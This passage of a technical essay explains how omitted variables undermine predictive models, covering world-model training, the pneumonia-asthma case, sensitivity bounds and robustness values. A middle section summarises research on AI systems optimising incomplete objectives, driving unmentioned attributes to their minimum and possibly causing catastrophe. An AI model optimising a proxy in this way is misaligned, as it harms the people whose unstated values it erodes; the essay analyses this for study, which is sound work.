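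Several recent methods try to make a sequence model keep the state without telling it what the state is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network g that predicts the transformer's next internal state h from its current one and the next token x:

ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training penalises the difference between the prediction ĥₜ₊₁ and the actual hₜ₊₁, alongside the usual loss for predicting tokens. In an ordinary transformer, hₜ can omit information about the past because later steps can look up the earlier tokens. The penalty discourages such omissions by training for closure, meaning that each internal state has to predict the next one without looking up those tokens.

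They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token. Once that token is known, g gives hₜ₊₁, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. The small network isn't needed when the model is in use. Unlike the method that made JEPA latents sensitive to actions, this one has no separate task of identifying which action occurred.

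Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that training a model to predict several tokens ahead can create false shortcuts. Suppose the training data contain only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict E two steps ahead also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. They counter this by pulling each long-range prediction towards the internal state that the model reaches by following the real path.

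The table compares these methods with ordinary training on the taxi routes. The rows can't be compared with each other because the models and detours differ.

| Test | Compression | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, random walks, random turns for 75% of moves | 0.65 → 0.71 | 85% → 95% |
| Beckmann and colleagues' retest of the same method, least likely legal turns for up to 75% of moves | 0.523 → 0.556 | 77.5% → 78.5% |
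| Zhong and colleagues, shortest paths, random turns for 1% of moves | 0.108 → 0.143 | 69.2% → 73.3% |

The gains are modest. In Teoh and colleagues' own test, predicting several tokens ahead also reached 95% with detours, although its compression score was only 0.64. In the retest, next-latent prediction had a clearer effect on the internal map, raising the street probe's success from 81.9% to 94.8%. In the third row, distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so the model became better at merging histories partly by confusing different states. None of the methods changed the results as much as replacing shortest paths with random walks did in the original study.

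Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, got a much larger effect by hiding part of the input. They built small worlds of 1,024 states whose actions obey a rule, for example that "right" always undoes "left". They withheld some transitions that follow from the rule and the other transitions. If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from 1 to 2, even if that transition was never shown to the model.

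Ordinary training shows the model every state along a path. An alternative uses the same paths but shows only the starting state and the actions, so the model has to work out the states in between. For three kinds of rule, this alternative averaged 96% accuracy on the withheld transitions, compared with under 1% for ordinary training.

A linear model, in which each state is a vector and each action is a matrix, helps explain the difference. To predict where "left, right" leads without seeing the state in between, the model must multiply the starting vector by both matrices and get the same vector back. If this works for enough starting states, the matrix for "right" must undo the matrix for "left" everywhere, including in the withheld cases. When the intermediate state is visible, the model can learn each step separately, and nothing forces one matrix to undo the other.

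The method also helped in more realistic settings. On scans of real homes, it raised accuracy on withheld movements from 13% to 66%. In language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on articles about family and similar relations, it raised accuracy on rules such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent" from 0% to 81%.

The models did not learn from either kind of training that repeating one action a fixed number of times returns to the start. Language models also failed to infer "child" from "parent", where one person can have several children. Accuracy was 95% for transitions that take one step of inference and 49% for those that take two. Training on longer paths improved accuracy on the harder cases.

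## Acting on an incomplete predictor: restoring variables and bounding the damage

A forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. When a prediction guides a decision about the case it describes, however, the decision can change the dropped variables. If π is the rule for turning predictions into actions, the outcome follows

p(y|z,π) = Σᵤ p(y|z,u) p(u|z,π)

A model learns from data collected under the old rule. Using the model introduces a new rule, which can change how common each value of u is among cases with the same z and so make the model wrong.

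### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with one of the methods, which produced readable rules. It learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general.

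The dropped variable was the treatment. One of the project's datasets describes 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, using 46 features such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. None of these features records the care a patient later received.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of asthma patients received intensive care and 5% of them died, while 25% died among the 10% who did not receive it. The overall death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, which looks safely below average. If a hospital sends every asthma patient home because of that figure, and the untreated patients in the records were typical, 25% will die. The risks with and without intensive care, p(y|z,u), have not changed, but the share of patients receiving it has fallen from 90% to zero.

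Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model works well for health insurers and needs repair only if it will guide treatment. An insurer that uses it to set prices doesn't change anyone's care, so the omission is safe in that use.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and there were several possible fixes, none of which supplies the missing variable:

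- Retraining without asthma patients leaves the model with no evidence about them.
- Removing the asthma feature gives these patients the risk of similar patients without asthma, which is probably too low. The model might also recover the pattern from related features, such as wheezing.
- Relabelling every asthma patient as a death confuses needing care with dying.

The team rejected the networks mainly because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, which could lead the networks to underestimate their risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them correct the weight on asthma by hand.

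Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that sums one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843) and just as easy to edit. Its curves again showed the asthma pattern, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A readable model makes such patterns easier to notice, but correcting the risk still requires medical knowledge or new data.

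### Changing a variable that summarises others

Sometimes the action changes a kept variable directly, and the result depends on how the action changes it. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. Suppose LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it (medical claims that were not checked for the post). One diet could raise the total by raising LDL and another by raising HDL, so two studies of "raising cholesterol" could reach opposite conclusions.

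The post's remedy is to use a summary variable for causal claims only if every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect, a condition it takes from a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues. This resembles the condition for merging the states of a Markov chain, except that it concerns interventions. Whether a variable meets it also depends on the outcome. Total cholesterol, for example, would be an adequate variable for a disease that responded only to the total.

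### Optimising an objective that leaves something out

An optimiser pushes the variables a model keeps as far as it can, so it can make a harmless omission damaging. Suppose the true value of a project is √z + √u, where z and u are the amounts spent on two activities. In every past project, managers split the budget evenly, so the value was always 2√z. A model that uses only z predicts this perfectly, and no test on the recorded data could reveal that u matters.

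A manager with a budget of 10 uses the model to choose z. The model predicts a value of 6.32 for z = 10, but spending everything on z leaves u = 0, and the true value is 3.16. An even split would give a true value of 4.47.

Early results can be encouraging. If the manager starts with z = 1 and u = 9, moving money to z raises the true value from 4 to 4.47 at the halfway point. The true value then falls to 4 at z = 9 and to 3.16 at z = 10. The predicted value rises throughout.

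*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem, in which a designer gives an AI system an incomplete objective. The state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a minimum. True value increases with every attribute, but the objective includes only some of them. Raising any attribute makes a resource constraint harder to meet, so raising some attributes can require lowering others.

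Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing an objective that includes only the first two leads to 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. They found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

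Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition, called compactness, is that for any level of value, the feasible states with at least that value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value down to any level you name, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

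*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example of how this happens. True value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the objective includes only x. The highest possible true value is 6.64. If y can't fall below 0, the optimiser sets y to 0 and x to 4.25, so true value is 4.25. If y can fall to −10, x rises only to 4.32 and true value drops to −5.68. The optimiser lowers y by 10 to raise x by 0.07 because the objective leaves out y.

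### Replies to the theorem

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem describes only what would happen if an attribute could fall far enough. If y cannot fall below 0, someone who starts at x = y = 2 ends up better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any value function with a floor, though an incomplete objective can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If value can never fall below −100, every state within the resource limit is worth at least −100, and since the resource limit here ignores the attributes' minimums, those states extend without bound.

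Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance holds if every best affordable state has some unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Optimising the objective then can't end in the best state.
- Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and every affordable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the objective then eventually makes things worse than they are.

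The manager who starts with z = 1 and u = 9 satisfies both conditions, because the current value is 4 and no budget with u = 0 is worth more than 3.16. A manager who has spent only 1 on each activity and left 8 unspent does not satisfy Actual Balance, because the current value is 2 and optimising even the incomplete objective improves on it. Actual Balance is therefore the more useful condition for deciding whether to optimise, though it describes only where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

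An objective that includes every attribute can still be dangerous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that increase with every attribute but trade them off wrongly. In the budget example, maximizing 100z + u puts the whole budget into z, even though the objective includes both activities. They prove that such an objective can lead to any efficient state, meaning one where no attribute can rise without another falling, so the worst possible result is the worst efficient state, which is 3.16 in this example. They do not show that training is likely to produce such objectives.

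One response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces good outcomes. In the budget example, stopping anywhere between z = 1 and z = 9 gives a better result than the starting point.

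Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the unmentioned attributes constant. If the manager with 8 units unspent keeps u at 1, z can rise to 9 and the value to 4, instead of 3.16. They also suggest updating the objective regularly, so that resources go where they currently add the most value. In the budget example, one more unit on z adds 0.41 to the value when z is 1, while one more unit on u adds only 0.16 when u is 9, so money should move to z until both are 5. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its contribution to true value, and people use incomplete objectives because they can't measure these. Stopping when things get worse requires less information, but the harm may be delayed or have another cause.

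### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on what anyone can find out about u. A builder can work through these steps in order:

1. Check whether u could change the decision. If it couldn't, or if measuring it would cost more than it is worth, leave it out. In the budget example, taking u into account is worth at most 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31.
2. If someone can record u, record it and retrain. If the network's representation already contains u, a new last layer fitted to balanced data may be enough.
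3. If nobody can record u but its effects persist, add past values of the kept variables.
4. If u always accompanies a kept variable, collect cases where the two come apart, from another site or an experiment.
5. If the data contain some exceptions and you know what mix of u to expect, reweight the cases.
6. Otherwise, state the conditions under which the model is valid and refuse to predict outside them.

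Recording u takes care when u is itself a decision. A pneumonia model can't take the treatment as an ordinary input, because doctors choose it after seeing the prediction. The model should instead predict each patient's risk both with and without intensive care. This requires records of asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. If doctors withheld it because those patients seemed less ill, their outcomes will make going without it look too safe. Randomly assigning care would solve the problem, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical.

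For reweighting, each case gets the weight

w = p_new(u|z) / p_train(u|z)

In the worked example with a cue and a cause, the two agree in 95% of training cases and 50% of later cases. Reweighting gives the training cases where they agree a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53, and the exceptions, where they disagree, a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The exceptions dominate the estimates, so 10,000 cases have an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², of only about 1,900. Reweighting is impossible if the data contain no exceptions.

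Reweighting also can't replace a missing input. If the model receives only the cue, reweighting, like recalibration, corrects its confidence without improving its accuracy. If the input also contains the cause, relying on the cue doesn't improve the model's fit to the reweighted data.

A predictor's stated range of validity has to cover the conditions of use as well as the inputs. A detector with a separate representation can reject unusual inputs, but a pneumonia patient with asthma isn't unusual, so a hospital would need explicit rules, such as referring every asthma patient to a physician and reviewing the model whenever admission policy changes.

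### Why keeping everything is not the answer

Using every available variable to avoid these dangers can make predictions worse. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) show this with a solvable model in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*. In the model, the outcome is a weighted sum of P independent features plus noise, and a linear regression estimates the weights from N cases. The researchers discard some of the features before fitting and calculate the expected error on new cases.

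Let q be the share of features kept and η the share of the signal those features carry. Let γ = P/N, and let S be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. When qγ is below 1, the error, in units of the noise variance, is

R = [(1 − η)S + qγ] / (1 − qγ)

Discarding features loses signal, which raises the first term. It also leaves fewer weights to estimate from the same data, which lowers qγ. If the discarded features are weak enough, the second effect is larger.

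The table gives the error for 900 features and S = 4, with true weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. Always predicting the average outcome would give an error of 4.

| Features kept | Error with 1,200 cases | Error with 12,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| All but the weakest 30% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| All but the strongest 30% | 6.6 | 2.8 |

Discarding the weakest features cuts the error by more than half when there are 1,200 cases, but doubles it when there are ten times as many, because the regression can then estimate even the small weights well.

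Ridge regression provides part of this benefit without discarding any features. It adds a penalty that shrinks all the weights. With all 900 features and the best penalty, the error falls from 3.0 to 1.15. Discarding the weakest 30% as well lowers it to 0.90, so coarse-graining still helps, but much less than the table suggests.

The model assumes linear effects, uncorrelated features, and test cases from the same source as the training data, and it depends on someone knowing which features are weak. Nguyen and colleagues rank features by their contribution under training conditions, so a treatment that every patient received would rank as worthless because it never varied. Weakness in the training data justifies dropping a feature only if the feature will stay weak in use.

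Extra variables can also distort estimates of an action's effect, however much data there is. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, warn that adding variables indiscriminately can create bias or increase it. Suppose a drug saves pneumonia patients by raising their blood oxygen. A regression that includes oxygen measured after treatment compares treated and untreated patients with the same oxygen level, so the drug appears to do nothing.

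### Bounds for a variable nobody can measure

When nobody can measure u, it may still be possible to limit how wrong the prediction could be. Because p(y|z) is an average of p(y|z,u) over u, it must lie between the extremes:

minᵤ p(y|z,u) ≤ p(y|z) ≤ maxᵤ p(y|z,u)

This is true for any mix of u, including one that an action creates. In the invented asthma figures, the risk of death must be between 5% and 25%. If at least half of the patients will receive intensive care, the upper limit falls to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%.

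A range can be enough for a decision. If these patients' risk is between 5% and 15% and the hospital admits anyone whose risk exceeds 4%, it should admit them whatever their treatment would be. If its threshold is 10%, the range doesn't determine whether to admit them, and the hospital has a reason to find out more about u.

The extremes need a source, such as an earlier study that measured u or a small sample in which someone records it. The original data may barely constrain them. Suppose a hospital knows that 7% of its asthma patients died and that 90% received intensive care, but not who received it. The death rate b without intensive care could be anything from 0 to 70%, because 0.1 × b can't exceed 7%. When u determines the outcome completely, as in the example with a cue and a cause, the bounds are 0 and 1, so they rule nothing out.

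### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett ask how strong an omitted variable would have to be to explain away an effect estimated by linear regression. Their example comes from Darfur, where survivors injured in attacks on their villages held more pro-peace attitudes than other survivors. The regression controls for village, gender and several other variables. But perhaps people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes beforehand.

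An omitted variable can create a false effect only if it is related to both the exposure (here, injury) and the outcome (attitudes). The robustness value (RV) sets one threshold for the strength of both relationships. Omitted variables can't reduce the estimated effect to zero if they explain less than this share of the remaining variation in the exposure and less than this share in the outcome. The remaining variation in the exposure is what the recorded variables don't explain in the regression. For the outcome, it is what the recorded variables and the exposure together don't explain.

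The calculation needs only the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, df (roughly the number of cases minus the number of fitted coefficients):

f = |t| / √df

RV = ½ [ √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ]

With t = 4 and df = 400, f is 0.2 and the robustness value is 18.1%. An omitted variable that explained 18.1% of the remaining variation in both the exposure and the outcome could eliminate the estimated effect. One that explained about 10% of each could make the estimate statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

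A variable can fall below 18.1% on one side and still eliminate the effect if it is strong enough on the other. If a is the share it explains of the outcome and b the share of the exposure, it needs

a × b / (1 − b) ≥ f²

A variable that explains half of the variation in the exposure needs to explain only 4% of the variation in the outcome. If it explains all of the remaining variation in the outcome, it needs to explain only 3.8% of the variation in the exposure.

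Whether the 18% is reassuring depends on what an omitted variable could plausibly explain, since it is not the probability that the effect is false. In Darfur, the attackers targeted women for sexual violence but otherwise attacked almost indiscriminately within a village. One could therefore argue that no omitted variable is as closely related to injury as gender is. Cinelli and Hazlett provide a formal way to calculate how much a variable as strong as gender could change the estimate. They show that the common informal comparison with recorded variables can mislead, because the omitted variable distorts the figures used for the comparison. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) describes a related fault in earlier methods, which can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the recorded controls correlate with the omitted variable.

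A high t-value doesn't guarantee robustness either. With a t-value of 4 and 40,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 2%. More data can make a tiny effect statistically clear by reducing random error, but a weak omitted variable can still explain the effect.

The robustness value applies only to a coefficient in a linear regression. The pneumonia models predict a probability of death, and some of them use curves and interactions, so a hospital can't use the robustness value to decide how far to trust a patient's predicted risk. For effect estimates from other kinds of model, *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) provides plots of how strong an omitted variable would have to be to cause a given bias. The robustness value also describes only the data behind the estimate. An effect with a robustness value of 18% in one hospital's records could disappear at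 another hospital if it depends on a treatment that only the first provides.
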